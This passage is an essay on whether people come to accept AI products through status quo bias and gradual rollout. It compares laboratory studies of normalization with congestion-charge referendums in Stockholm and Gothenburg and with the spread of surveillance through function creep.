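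Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a gap of about this size in a question about office rents. Students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older building and a newer, better located one. Those who started in the older building would give up about 10% of the rent to move to the newer one, while those who started in the newer one wanted a 22% reduction to move to the older one, with both figures expressed on the same base. Something similar could happen with an AI feature. People weigh what they would lose by getting it before its release and what they would lose without it afterwards, so their preference could reverse even if they have learned nothing new.

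But loss aversion cannot fully explain status quo bias. Respondents to the 1988 questionnaire showed it even on questions that did not present anything as a gain or a loss, including those about the safety budget and car colours. The car colour result has since failed to replicate, but the budget result replicated best of all. Inertia could also explain part of the mug result, since a person who barely cares whether she has a mug or a few dollars has little reason to trade in either direction.

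People who would feel a loss if a chatbot were removed have come close to endorsing it, while people who keep it out of inertia may not value it at all, so their reason for keeping it matters for consent.

### When staying put is reasonable

Preferring the status quo can be reasonable. Switching often takes money or effort, and if that outweighs the improvement, a sensible person stays where she is. Comparing the alternatives also takes time, so someone who once looked into health plans carefully may reasonably decide not to do it again every year.

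People may also prefer the existing option because it has proved reliable. Suppose two brands of car each have an 80% chance of being reliable, and a buyer picks one at random. If her car runs well for ten years, she knows that brand is reliable, while the other still has only an 80% chance, so she should buy the same brand again. A person who has used a chatbot for a year without trouble can reason the same way, in which case she accepts it more because of what she has learned, not because of bias.

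These arguments cannot fully explain the experiments, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser ruled out switching costs or made them trivial, and they told participants no more about the current option than about the others. Participants may still have assumed some switching costs. Xiao and colleagues point out that someone imagining a new academic job could easily think of the cost of moving and the friends she would leave behind.

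Outside the laboratory, people's reasonable grounds for sticking with a product give limited support to a company's claim that the public approves of it. People who stay on WhatsApp for the sake of their relatives show only that leaving is hard. Someone who thinks "somebody must have checked this" is following a rule that works well for medicines and bridges, but applying it to an AI product that no public body approved credits the product with scrutiny that never took place.

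### Does existence make a thing seem good?

Status quo bias affects what people choose. In *The Existence Bias* (2009), Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall asked whether people also treat the mere existence of something as evidence that it is good. In one experiment, they described two versions of a university degree requirement to students and varied which one they said was in force. Students rated the existing version more favourably, although any change would come too late to affect them.

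That result is not very dependable. Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024), in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, adapted the design for 137 students, who showed no preference for the existing requirement. In two further studies, students did favour the status quo. On a nine-point scale, they shifted by about three quarters of a point towards whichever city council candidate was the incumbent, and by about nine tenths of a point towards whichever rule on roadside billboards was presented as the law.

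A different effect appeared much more consistently in that work. Participants wanted more and stronger reasons to change an arrangement than to keep it. Across seven samples totaling 535 people, the gap averaged 0.69 standard deviations, which psychologists consider medium to large. It appeared even in the study where students had no preference for the existing requirement.

In the billboard study, 130 students read a table of evidence on eight points. When the evidence favoured the existing rule, they thought it clearly justified keeping that rule. When equally strong evidence favoured the other rule, they thought keeping the existing rule and changing it were about equally justified.

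This laboratory finding supports the critics' case more than any other. People demand stronger reasons for changing things than for keeping them as they are. Once a system is out, that higher standard works against the people it used to protect, who would rather not have the system, even if opinion of the system stays the same. A company that launches first has shifted the burden of proof onto its opponents, and each further stage of the rollout shifts it again.

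People can still respond to evidence. When the table favoured a change, the students' final preferences no longer depended on which billboard rule was in force, although the test for this pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Clear evidence of harm should therefore be able to overcome the advantage of already being in place. Mixed evidence, which is what the public usually gets about a new technology, did not remove that advantage.

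People also seem to judge a practice more favorably when it has existed for a long time. In a 2009 experiment on a representative sample of US adults, Crandall, Eidelman and two colleagues found more support for torturing detainees among respondents told that the practice was more than 40 years old than among those told it was new. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) argues that such effects depend on how much a person resists change. Its reanalysis of earlier data found a preference for a long-standing practice among Americans who identified as more Republican. Blanchar and Eidelman (2021), in *Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality*, found that people vary in how readily they assume that long-standing things are good, and that this variation predicts how legitimate they think social inequality is. A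 small average shift in opinion may therefore combine large shifts in some people with almost none in others.

### Old technologies and new ones

Few of these experiments concern technology. One exception is *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022), which reports four studies with 2,454 participants in total. In the first, the researchers described aerogel, an extremely light material that few people have heard of. They told some participants that it was invented 15 years before their birth, and others that it was invented 15 years after. People rated its effect on society more favourably if they believed it was older than they were. The difference was small, at a quarter of a standard deviation.

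Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated the aerogel experiment with 396 people and found a difference of only 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This failed replication does not refute the original result, because a study of that size would miss a true effect of 0.25 standard deviations about three times in ten, and the plausible range around Wu's estimate includes the original figure. For now, the experimental evidence that a technology's age improves its reputation is weak.

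In their other three studies, Smiley and Fisher found that people's age when a real technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it, with people more positive about inventions that predated their earliest memories. This finding is correlational, and people of different ages differ in many other ways. If the explanation is right, however, it counts against the view of critics who expect AI to become normal within a few years. Normalization would then happen largely as one generation replaces another, and the first voters with no memory of a world without ChatGPT will not come of age until the late 2030s.

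Coffee shows how hard it is to interpret a long change of opinion. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* notes that many people once considered coffee an unacceptable drug, and that some countries banned it. The paper uses this to argue that status quo bias contributes to modern unease about drugs that improve thinking. But people also had plenty of time to find out that coffee was fairly harmless, so they may have come to accept it through habituation, learning or both.

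The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a way to expose status quo bias. Someone who thinks that either increasing or reducing a quantity would be bad should explain why the present amount is the best. People can also use the test to question a system that is already in place. Someone who opposes both removing an AI feature and extending it could ask herself why the company stopped at exactly the right point.

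### How the common becomes normal

Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality: Part Descriptive, Part Prescriptive*, studied what people mean when they call something normal. For quantities such as the hours of television a person watches in a day, some participants estimated the average, some gave the ideal, and others gave the normal amount. The normal amounts tended to fall between the average and the ideal. In a further study, people learned about an unfamiliar category and combined what was typical of it with what was good into a single idea of normality.

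A practice could gain moral standing by spreading. As more companies put chatbots into their apps, the average changes, and people's sense of what is normal changes with it. Since "normal" also carries some approval, people may find it harder to treat the practice as an outrage.

The finding also limits the critics' claim, because what people consider normal depends partly on their ideals. If nearly everyone thinks a common practice is bad, it will seem less normal than its frequency alone would suggest. Spam, for example, has been common for decades and is still widely seen as bad. Bear and Knobe showed that people mix judgements about what is common with judgements about what is good, but not that people come to see a practice as good because it has become common.

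### Rationalization and resistance

Rationalization means judging a situation more favourably because one feels stuck with it, whereas status quo bias can occur without that feeling. Psychologists had long had evidence that people rationalize restrictions, but also that they resist them. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) tried to work out when each happens.

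Participants in one study read about new restrictions on drivers, such as lower speed limits in cities. Some read that the restriction was certain to take effect, while others read that there was a small chance it would not. Compared with a control group, people who thought it was certain viewed it more favourably and valued the freedom they were losing less, while people who thought it might still fail disliked it more and valued the freedom more.

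If the result holds for technology, people will object most to a trial they can still end, because objecting might work, and they will view a permanent launch more favourably. A company that compared the two might conclude that the public prefers permanent launches, when people had only stopped resisting something they could not change. Favourable opinion is therefore weakest as evidence of consent when people can no longer refuse.

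The paper's findings call for caution because they are based on only two studies, and reading about a speed limit is much milder than living under one. The wider theory, cognitive dissonance, has also had problems. It holds that people find it unpleasant when their actions and beliefs conflict, and often relieve the discomfort by changing their beliefs. In a famous 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a tedious task had been enjoyable. Students who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20, apparently because the small payment gave them little excuse for lying.

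In 2024, Vaidis and colleagues reported a test of cognitive dissonance theory with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. The theory predicts that people who write an essay against their own opinion will change their attitudes more if they feel free to refuse than if they feel they have no choice. The study did not find this difference. Writing such an essay did shift opinions more than writing about something neutral, so behaviour may well influence attitudes, but the classic explanation looks less secure than textbooks suggest.

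People can become more attached to something they chose than to something they were given. In an experiment by Ellen Langer that Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe, people held cards in a lottery with a $50 prize. Those who had received a card at random would sell it for $1.96 on average, close to its true value of $1.85, while those who had picked their own card wanted $8.67. People might therefore be more loyal to an AI feature they had to switch on than to one that simply appeared, though fewer of them would probably use it.

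### Failing to notice gradual change

The experiments described so far compare an existing arrangement with a new one, but none varies whether the change comes all at once or in steps. Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested this difference in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*. Participants approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in jars of pennies, and the estimators had a reason to exaggerate. The estimates became inflated either gradually or abruptly. Across four studies, participants were less likely to object to gradual inflation, partly because they did not notice it.

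The 2009 paper is the closest laboratory match to the critics' story, but its finding needs an independent replication before anyone relies heavily on it. Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the paper, in 2025 after an investigation found her responsible for research misconduct in four other papers. She denies falsifying data.

Evidence about people's own behaviour suggests the opposite. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Köbis and colleagues ran four experiments in which participants could bribe an official in a game. Participants were more likely to commit serious corruption when the chance came abruptly than when they had already engaged in minor corruption. The two papers don't contradict each other, because acting corruptly is different from watching someone else do it. But they do show that small steps don't always make people more accepting.

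The watchdogs in the penny-jar study failed partly because each change was hard to see, but Meta gave weeks of notice before its advertising change. Gradual erosion is therefore a better model for unannounced software changes than for steps that make the news.

### How much does the pace matter?

A simple model with invented numbers shows why small steps might avoid objections, and when they would not. Suppose a system's reach runs from 0 to 10, and each person has a reference point, the reach she currently regards as ordinary. She objects when the system's reach exceeds her reference point by more than 3. Everyone starts with a reference point of 0.

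If a company goes straight from 0 to 10, the gap between the new system and what people are used to is 10, and they object. If it takes five steps of 2, and people fully adjust after each one, the gap is never more than 2. The system reaches 10 without objection, though people would have rejected it if it had come all at once.

Now suppose people close only half the gap before the next step arrives.

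| Step | Reach | Reference point when the step arrives | Gap | Objection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Yes |

The steps are the same size as before, but people now object at the third because they have not caught up with the earlier changes and the gaps accumulate. A company could avoid this by waiting twice as long between steps. People would then close half the gap and half of what remained, or three quarters in total, before the next step. The gap would rise towards about 2.7 and stay below 3.

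More generally, if each step widens the gap by *s* and people close a fraction *a* of it before the next step, the gap moves towards *s*/*a*. Normalization in this model depends on the size of the steps relative to how quickly people adjust, so a fast rollout in small steps can provoke as much resistance as a slower one in large steps. Critics who claim that AI companies are wearing down opposition often also complain that AI is moving too fast for people to keep up. That is a problem for their claim, because the model predicts more objections if people cannot keep up.

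Nobody knows how quickly people adjust their reference points for AI, or whether they have a single reference point. In research on investors, Arkes and colleagues (2008) found that people adjusted their reference point for a share price more after a gain than after a loss of the same size. If the same holds for AI, people should get used to a feature faster when they experience it as a benefit than when they experience it as an intrusion.

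The model also leaves out how experience changes a person's tolerance. A bad accident at step two might lower it from 3 units of change to 1, and a year of good service might raise it to 5. The model doesn't cover what happens after a person objects, either, and a company may ignore the objection.

### From imaginary choices to politics

After reading the scenario, participants in the replication by Xiao and colleagues typically spent between 20 and 31 seconds on each choice. They had no history with the options and knew the status quo only from a sentence on a screen. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected experiments like this to understate status quo bias, because in real life people also have habits, reputations and past commitments to protect, and may not notice that there is a decision to make. That seems right for health insurance, since most people would rather not think about it.

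Politics adds pressures against acceptance. Campaigners, journalists, unions and opposition parties have reasons to keep reminding people of what they disliked, and experiments on car colours include no such opposition. Political opinions also concern what other people should be allowed to do. Someone may keep an AI assistant on her phone out of inertia and still vote for a candidate who promises to restrict such assistants in schools.

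The arrangements in these experiments also stay fixed, while AI systems change every few months. Experimenters can separate normalization from learning by varying whether a rule exists while holding constant everything participants know about it. Outside the laboratory, the two happen together, because people who use a released chatbot become familiar with it while also seeing its useful answers and embarrassing mistakes.

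Acceptance of AI fell in Switzerland after the generative AI boom. Status quo bias may still have been at work there, but something stronger may have outweighed it. Finding out which influence is stronger requires surveying the public before and after a disputed change takes effect, as Laurin did in three field studies published in 2018 and as researchers did when Stockholm began charging drivers to enter the city.

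## Do real publics change their minds once a disputed policy is in force?

Stockholm residents changed their minds about a congestion charge, a fee for driving into a crowded area at busy times. Most opposed the charge until the city tried it in 2006. Residents voted to keep it later that year, and by 2011 almost 70% of those with an opinion supported it. Researchers surveyed residents several times during this period, which provides some evidence about why opinion changed. Opinion in other cities changed less, or not at all.

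### A trial imposed on Stockholm

In 2002 Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised that the city would have no road tolls during the next term. But the party needed the Greens to govern nationally, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charging in the capital. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that in the furious debate that followed, 39% of newspaper articles about the charge were negative and 3% were positive. Local Social Democrats privately saw the charge as "the most expensive way ever devised to commit political suicide", according to Eliasson's *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014).

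Opponents called for a referendum because they were sure they would win. The Social Democrats quietly welcomed the idea, since people could then vote against the charge and still vote for the party. But the referendum took place in September 2006, after the trial.

The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July. Drivers paid the equivalent of one or two euros each time they crossed the boundary of the inner city on a weekday, up to six euros a day. Traffic across the boundary dropped at once and settled about 22% below its 2005 level, which cut congestion by 30–50%. The city then switched the charge off, and most of the traffic came back. By September, voters had recently experienced the city both with and without the charge, and 53% chose to keep it.

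Only the vote in the city of Stockholm counted. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) reports that about half of the neighbouring municipalities also held referendums, and that a majority opposed the charge if all the votes are added together. That total exaggerates the opposition, because the municipalities that chose to vote were generally more hostile than the rest. The centre-right parties, which had opposed the charge, won the general election held on the same day, but they honoured the city's result and brought the charge back in August 2007.

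Eliasson compared surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge:

| Year | Certainly yes | Probably yes | Certainly no | Undecided | Support, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 20% | 18% | 41% | 11% | 43% |
| 2005 | 16% | 14% | 46% | 10% | 34% |
| 2006 (during the trial) | 32% | 16% | 35% | 8% | 53% |
| 2007 | 26% | 26% | 16% | 19% | 65% |
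| 2011 | 28% | 29% | 14% | 15% | 68% |

The size of the change depends on the starting point. Support fell by nine points in the year before the trial, so almost half of the 19-point rise during the trial only reversed that fall. Other polls give other starting figures. Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) cites one that found 43% support among the city's voters just before the trial, which would make the rise by the referendum only ten points. Support was still 25 points higher in 2011 than in 2004.

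Firm support did not grow after the trial. It was 32% in 2006 and 28% in 2011, while the share who would "probably" vote yes almost doubled and firm opposition fell sharply. Much of the later change therefore came from people no longer minding the charge very much, although those who would probably vote for it were doing more than putting up with it. Maria Börjesson, one of the researchers, told KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, that 70% of people "either like it or they have no problem with" it, a figure that combines endorsement with something closer to acquiescence.

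### Did people learn that the charge worked?

Eliasson found that belief in the charge's benefits barely changed as support for it grew, which is evidence against the popular explanation that people changed their minds because they saw the queues shrink. Slightly more people thought the charge reduced congestion once it had started, but by 2010 and 2011 belief in its benefits had fallen back to about the 2004 level, while support stayed high. In 2011, more people than ever said the charge had no effect, although the fall in traffic had lasted.

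People who believed in the charge's benefits were always much more likely to support it. But support rose within every group. Among people who thought the charge did nothing, support more than tripled from its lowest point, and among drivers who paid the charge often, it rose from 15% to 53%. So although belief in the benefits helps predict who supported the charge in a given year, it does little to explain why support grew.

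To separate learning from normalization in this way, researchers must survey people both before and after the policy starts. They ask what people think the policy does, how much it burdens them and whether they support it. They then calculate how far support would have risen if only those beliefs and burdens had changed.

Suppose that before a policy starts, 40% of people think it will work. Of these, 60% support it, compared with 20% of everyone else, so total support is 36%. A year later, 50% think it works. If support within each group had stayed the same, total support would now be 40%. If total support is actually 56%, the change in beliefs accounts for only four points of the 20-point rise. Eliasson's similar calculation, with 12 groups, left most of the change in support in Stockholm unexplained.

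Normalization could explain the remaining part, but so could learning that the survey did not ask about. Many people had expected packed trains, technical failures and disruption to their own lives, and they may have changed their minds when life went on much as before. Eliasson accepts that this played some part but doubts that it can explain such a large and lasting rise in every group, including people without cars. People may also have come to expect more from the charge before they would call its benefits "large", which would change what their answers meant.

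The calculation can also be wrong in the other direction if it counts rationalization as learning. Someone who has grown used to a charge may decide that it must be working. In Stockholm, people who often paid the charge believed in its benefits less than others did, which suggests that people's interests shape their factual beliefs.

### Changes of mind that people did not notice

Many people in Stockholm didn't notice that their attitudes to the charge had changed. In the 2006 survey, 29% said they had become more positive about it that year. A year later, only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006, fewer than the 19% or so who must have switched to supporting the charge. Eliasson concluded that more than half of the change in attitudes had gone unnoticed. That fraction is approximate, because the two surveys questioned different people, and the first covered the whole county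 while the second covered only the city.

Car owners also underestimated how much their driving had changed. Their own accounts implied that they had cut their trips across the boundary by 5–10%, but private trips had fallen by about 30%.

Asking people whether and why they changed their minds is an unreliable way to detect normalization, because many will say they always thought as they do now. That answer does not prove they changed their minds without reasons, since people can forget the evidence that persuaded them. But a person who doesn't know her opinion has changed cannot ask herself whether it changed for a good reason.

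People also became less able to compare their journeys with those before the charge. In any year, 20–25% of Stockholm's workforce started a new job and 15–20% of its people moved house, so after a few years few residents were still making the same journey.

Eliasson's explanation, which he admits is partly speculative, is that most people had no settled view of congestion charging and judged it by an issue they already cared about. Some saw it as environmental protection, others as a tax or an attack on drivers. During the fight over the trial, both sides turned it into a moral question. The referendum then gave the charge a democratic basis, the former opponents adopted it, and the government reassured motorists by promising to spend the revenue on a new bypass. After that, people could treat it as a dull technical measure, like a parking fee.

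If he is right, Stockholm is an imperfect example of normalization. The charge came to seem ordinary partly because of a public vote and a cross-party deal, and a system that simply stayed in place would have had neither.

### Gothenburg's rise in support, and its vote against

Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, introduced a similar charge in January 2013. Its politicians had agreed to it in closed negotiations, mainly to raise money for a package of transport projects. Surveys there in November 2012 and November 2013 both came before any referendum, so a vote cannot explain the change between them.

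Leaving out the undecided, support rose from 33% to 50%. Hess and Börjesson (2017), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, analysed the answers of 1,582 people from the first survey and 1,426 from the second. In their model, a person's attitudes to the environment, taxation, equality and pricing, together with how often she pays the charge, add up to a score, *V*. She says that she would vote yes if

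*V* + ε > τ

where ε is a random element and τ is a threshold that is the same for everyone in that year. If people had become greener, their scores would have risen. If they had begun to judge the charge by different values, the weights that make up the score would have changed. Neither happened to any great extent. What changed was the threshold, which fell from 0.91 to 0.28. For a person with a score of zero, that raises the chance of a yes from 29% to 43%. The same sort of person, with the same values and the same bill, had become readier to support the charge.

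Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, used the two surveys to compare several explanations for the change in attitudes, including benefits and costs that differed from what people had expected. They concluded that status quo bias was the main cause. Some other factors contributed, but none of the change came from benefits being larger than expected.

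The size of the rise also fits. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations, which are based on student questionnaires, an option gains 17 percentage points when it becomes the status quo instead of the alternative. Support for Gothenburg's charge rose by exactly 17. The exact match must be luck, but it suggests that the effect is about as large in real politics as in the questionnaires. It also suggests that status quo bias alone could not have produced the 34-point rise in Stockholm between 2005 and 2011.

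This is the best evidence here for the second and third links in the critics' chain, but the researchers identified status quo bias largely by elimination, so what they call status quo bias could be the effect of something they didn't measure. The two surveys also had different respondents, and about six in ten of the people approached did not reply. Helsinki and Lyon, where no congestion charge was in force, provide some further support, because people there held broadly similar underlying attitudes but were much less favourable to charging.

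Gothenburg voted against its congestion charge in September 2014, after 20 months of charging, so status quo bias was not enough to win it majority support. A local tabloid had collected 57,000 signatures for the referendum. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2014), in *The Gothenburg congestion charge*, report that 57% voted to end the charge, though their later paper gives 55%. The vote was advisory, and the city council kept the charge to protect funding for a new rail tunnel, according to Transport & Environment's *Rail tunnel financing saves congestion charge in Gothenburg*.

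The charge survived in both cities, but for different reasons. Stockholm kept it because voters had come to support it. Gothenburg kept it because an expensive project depended on the revenue, even though most voters still opposed it. The charge's survival alone therefore doesn't show whether voters supported it.

Support in Gothenburg had fallen again by March 2016, after the authorities raised the charge to bring in more money and while criticism of the rail tunnel was growing (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017, *The Swedish Congestion Charges*). Any benefit the charge gained from being in force did not protect it from continuing argument about its purpose.

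### Does the change begin on the first day?

People have plenty of time to learn about a policy between surveys taken a year apart. The psychologist Kristin Laurin used shorter intervals in three field studies, published in 2018, that tested whether people start to rationalize a change once it takes effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* summarizes the studies.

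The first was an exploratory study of San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. People who answered after the ban took effect thought it less inconvenient, and less of a threat to their rights, than people who had answered the day before. One day gave them little time to learn from experience that they could manage without bottled water. But the two groups were made up of different people, so they may have differed in other ways.

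The second study followed 248 smokers in Ontario, where a new law banned smoking in certain places. Laurin asked them twice how often they had smoked there. Smokers whose second survey came before the ban gave much the same answer both times. Those whose second survey came after it said they had smoked there less than they had first reported, as if they were persuading themselves that they had not lost much. They may also have become more embarrassed to admit something that was now illegal.

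The third study surveyed a nationally representative sample of 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, and again in the week before and the week after his inauguration in January 2017. Participants were nearly twice as likely to report more positive attitudes after the inauguration as before it. Even people who disliked the idea of a Trump presidency became at least slightly more positive. The shift appeared whether or not they said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion.

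That last check is weaker than it looks, because it relies on people knowing what changed their minds, and the Stockholm surveys suggest that they often don't. The timing is better evidence, but the study measured opinion only a week into the presidency, and a small rise among people who still disapprove is far from support. Laurin's studies make it plausible that the start of a change has its own effect, but they can't show how long it lasts.

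Laurin argues that people rationalize a situation when it feels real, meaning that it is part of their lives now and they cannot escape it. If that is right, people should rationalize a law more than a product they can ignore.

### New York

The association's article appeared when New York expected to start a congestion charge in 2021. It also predicted that drivers there would probably view the charge at least slightly more favorably once it began, regardless of how it affected their journeys.

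The charge finally began in January 2025, at $9 a day for most cars entering Manhattan below 60th Street at peak times. A Siena College poll the month before had found the city's voters against it by 56% to 32%. In March, Siena found that 42% of them wanted to keep it and 35% to end it. Voters across the state remained more hostile, with 40% for ending it and 33% for keeping it.

Opinion moved in the predicted direction, but these polls cannot show why. New Yorkers may have changed their minds because they saw traffic in the zone fall. In February the Trump administration ordered an end to the charge, which gave voters in a mostly Democratic city a new reason to defend it. Siena also asked in December whether people supported the charge but in March whether it should stay, and status quo bias could make people answer those questions differently even if their opinion of the charge was the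 same.

### When the public pushes back

Some political scientists expect opinion to move against policy. Christopher Wlezien set out this idea in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), using Americans' views on government spending. In the thermostatic model, what people tell pollsters they want depends on the gap between their ideal and what they have:

*R* = *P\** − *P*

Here *P* is the current level of a policy, *P\** is the level people want, and *R* is how much more of it they want. If *P* rises and *P\** stays the same, *R* falls, and people begin to ask for less, much as a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Wlezien found this pattern most clearly for defence, where public demand for further increases fell when spending rose.

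Normalization would mean that people's ideal rises along with the policy. If *P\** rises by a fraction *k* of each increase in *P*, then *R* falls by only 1 − *k* for each unit of new policy. The public pushes back fully against every step if *k* is zero, and never pushes back if *k* is one, because its ideal then rises as much as the policy does. The defence findings suggest that, on spending at least, people's ideals do not simply follow policy.

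The thermostatic model and the Stockholm findings are compatible, because people can support what exists and still not want more. In 2013, over 70% of people in Stockholm supported the congestion charge, but 53% opposed extending it to the Essinge bypass. Planners had left this motorway free in 2006 because they thought the exemption was essential for public acceptance. Similarly, a person who says that AI is advancing too quickly may still want to keep the chatbot she already uses.

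The authorities extended the charge to the bypass anyway in January 2016 and raised the peak charge in the city centre by 75%. Börjesson and Kristoffersson found almost no criticism in the media. This is the closest the Stockholm case comes to a staged rollout. Support for the first step did not turn into majority support for the second, but by then too few people objected loudly enough to make it difficult.

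Research on policy feedback, the ways a policy changes the politics around it, gives no simple rule either. A policy can create its own defenders, as Social Security, the US public pension, did by giving older Americans a reason and the means to organise. But Erik Gahner Larsen reviewed dozens of studies in *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* (2019) and found that the effects varied a good deal with the policy and with what the researchers measured. Journals also tend to prefer studies that find an effect, so the published record may make feedback look more common than it is.

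### Bergen and the poll tax

The Norwegian city of Bergen has produced both results. In 1986 it put toll booths around its centre, which 54% of people opposed and 13% supported. Within a year, 50% were in favour. In February 2016 it replaced its flat toll with a congestion charge, which raised the rush-hour price by 80% and cut the price at other times by 24%.

*Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* describes five telephone surveys of about 600 people each, two before prices changed in 2016 and three after. The new prices cut the time drivers spent in queues by more than 7,000 hours a day. Average support on a seven-point scale was 3.85 before the change and 3.78 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Support fell in the west of the city, where drivers gained least, and rose slightly in the north, where they gained most, but the numbers were too small to prove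 a connection.

The researchers suggest that another version of the toll changed few minds because people in Bergen had argued about tolls for 30 years and had already chosen sides. An anti-toll movement called "Enough is enough!" formed, and its supporters later ran for the city council.

Britain's poll tax was a clearer failure. Margaret Thatcher's government introduced it in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales in 1990, replacing a local tax based on property values with a charge roughly the same for every adult in an area. Many people could see at once that they were paying more while richer neighbours paid less. Millions refused or failed to pay, and a protest in London turned into a riot. In 1991, with the tax in force across Britain, the government announced that it would replace it.

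### What separates the cases

Opinion seems to move most when people have not yet made up their minds. Stockholm in 2006 and Bergen in 1986 were trying something unfamiliar, whereas Bergen in 2016 was adjusting something people had fought over for decades. The 2016 change does not fit the idea that small steps wear people down, since it was a modest step in an existing system and won nobody over. A long rollout can give people time to organise against a system as well as time to get used to it.

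Visible benefits probably also affect how much support a policy starts with and how long that support lasts, although they do not explain the change in Stockholm. Gothenburg had little congestion to relieve, and more of its people depended on cars, so more of them paid and fewer gained. A 17-point rise from 33% leads to a tie, but from 43% it would have produced a comfortable majority. The poll tax offered even less to the people who lost from it.

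Support for a policy is also more likely to grow if the dispute over it ends. In Stockholm all the parties came to accept the congestion charge, and newspapers lost interest. In Gothenburg the dispute continued because of the rail tunnel, and in Bergen because of the protesters. There are only a few cases, and the conditions tend to occur together, so nobody can say how much each contributes.

### How far does this apply to AI products?

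The Gothenburg result should partly carry over to commercial technology. If status quo bias can raise support for a charge that works no better than people expected, it could also raise support for a chatbot that disappoints them. A developer therefore could not treat a rise in approval after a release as proof that people were impressed by its product.

The comparison is poor in other respects. Drivers in Stockholm paid a visible charge in return for a benefit to the whole city. Many AI products instead give the user an immediate benefit, while any harm falls on other people or comes later. People may therefore like a chatbot from the start, for reasons unrelated to its already being in place, and using it may teach them little about how it affects anyone else.

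Stockholm's charge also stayed much the same for ten years, so residents who supported it in 2011 were judging roughly what they had voted on. The city had published its aims in advance, and the evaluation of the trial produced almost 30 reports. Voters could then end the charge, and they had just seen the effects of doing so when it was switched off for seven weeks. Few companies offer anything similar. Their products change every few months, they hold much of the evidence themselves, and they don't suspend a product so that the public can decide whether to bring it back.

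The lack of a starting date also makes changes in acceptance harder for researchers to interpret. Support in Stockholm fell while people argued about the charge and rose once they were living with it. With AI, people argue about the next system while living with the last one, so both movements may be happening at once. A fall in acceptance could mean that exposure has made people hostile, or that they dislike the next system more in anticipation than they will once they live with it, as people in Stockholm did with the charge in 2005.

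## Did surveillance become accepted by spreading gradually?

Gradual spread explains the acceptance of surveillance less well than critics of staged AI rollout suggest. British street cameras were popular before they were common, most Americans did not know that the government was collecting their phone records, and poor Indians had little choice about joining a biometric identity scheme. But gradual spread did help governments and companies change what a system was for without asking anyone again. Critics like to cite surveillance systems because, unlike Stockholm's congestion charge, they often change after people have accepted them.

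### What counts as function creep?

Function creep is the use of a system for purposes beyond its original ones. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it. He defines it as a change in what a data-processing system is properly meant to do that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. To meet this definition, a system must change what it does rather than merely grow, but the change must look like more of the same, so that people who would have argued about it miss their chance.

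Denmark's police DNA database is a clear example of surveillance that became accepted by spreading gradually. Parliament approved it for serious crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson, and it opened in 2000. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) describes how police on the island of Bornholm responded to a burglary problem by using the database in a way nobody had mentioned in six years of debate. The law did not let them register burglars, but a loophole let them store unidentified DNA from any crime scene, and a new laboratory technique could get a DNA profile from saliva on a cigarette butt. In early 2001 a suspect's DNA matched four stored traces, which led to 44 charges. Other districts copied the method. By 2004 the database held more unidentified profiles from burglaries than profiles of all other types combined. In 2005 parliament changed the law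 so that police could register burglars too.

Parliament could have refused in 2005, but by then most police districts were already doing what it was asked to approve, and the practice had caught burglars. Bøge and Lauritsen use the case to argue that creep is never automatic, because somebody has to want the new use and be able to bring together the law, equipment and people it requires. Their second example, the linking of DNA databases across the European Union, supports this argument. Member countries were supposed to connect their databases by August 2011, but five years later the network was only partly working, mainly because replacing incompatible software was slow and expensive.

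Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, makes the opposite criticism of Koops. He argues that designers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so function creep is how they normally work. If so, people should judge a new system by everything its owner could do with it, and give little weight to its stated purpose. That is sensible advice about a database of faces, but it is too gloomy to predict that every system will be repurposed, because some never acquire the uses that people feared.

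### Britain's street cameras

British towns began installing street cameras in the late 1980s to deter crime and reassure shoppers. In February 1993 two boys led the toddler James Bulger out of a shopping centre near Liverpool and killed him, and newspapers and broadcasters repeatedly showed the camera footage. The cameras had not prevented the crime, and *Living in Surveillance Societies* (Murakami Wood and Webster, 2009) adds that the footage misled police about the killers' ages. But the footage created a demand for cameras, and the government set up competitions in which towns bid for money to install them. Between 1996 and 1999 cameras took almost four-fifths of the crime prevention budget, according to *The Banality of Security* (Goold, Loader and Thumala, 2013). In 1996, before there were any evaluations of the cameras, the home secretary, Michael Howard, said he was sure evaluations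 would show that they worked.

Murakami Wood and Webster call the result normalization. They argue that people liked cameras because they represented a state doing something about crime and somebody watching out for them, and that television programmes made from camera footage taught viewers to enjoy surveillance. These explanations are plausible, but the article has no measurements of opinion over time to test them. The survey it cites for public support dates from 1992, before the Bulger case and before most of the cameras were installed, so that support cannot have come from years of living with cameras on every high street.

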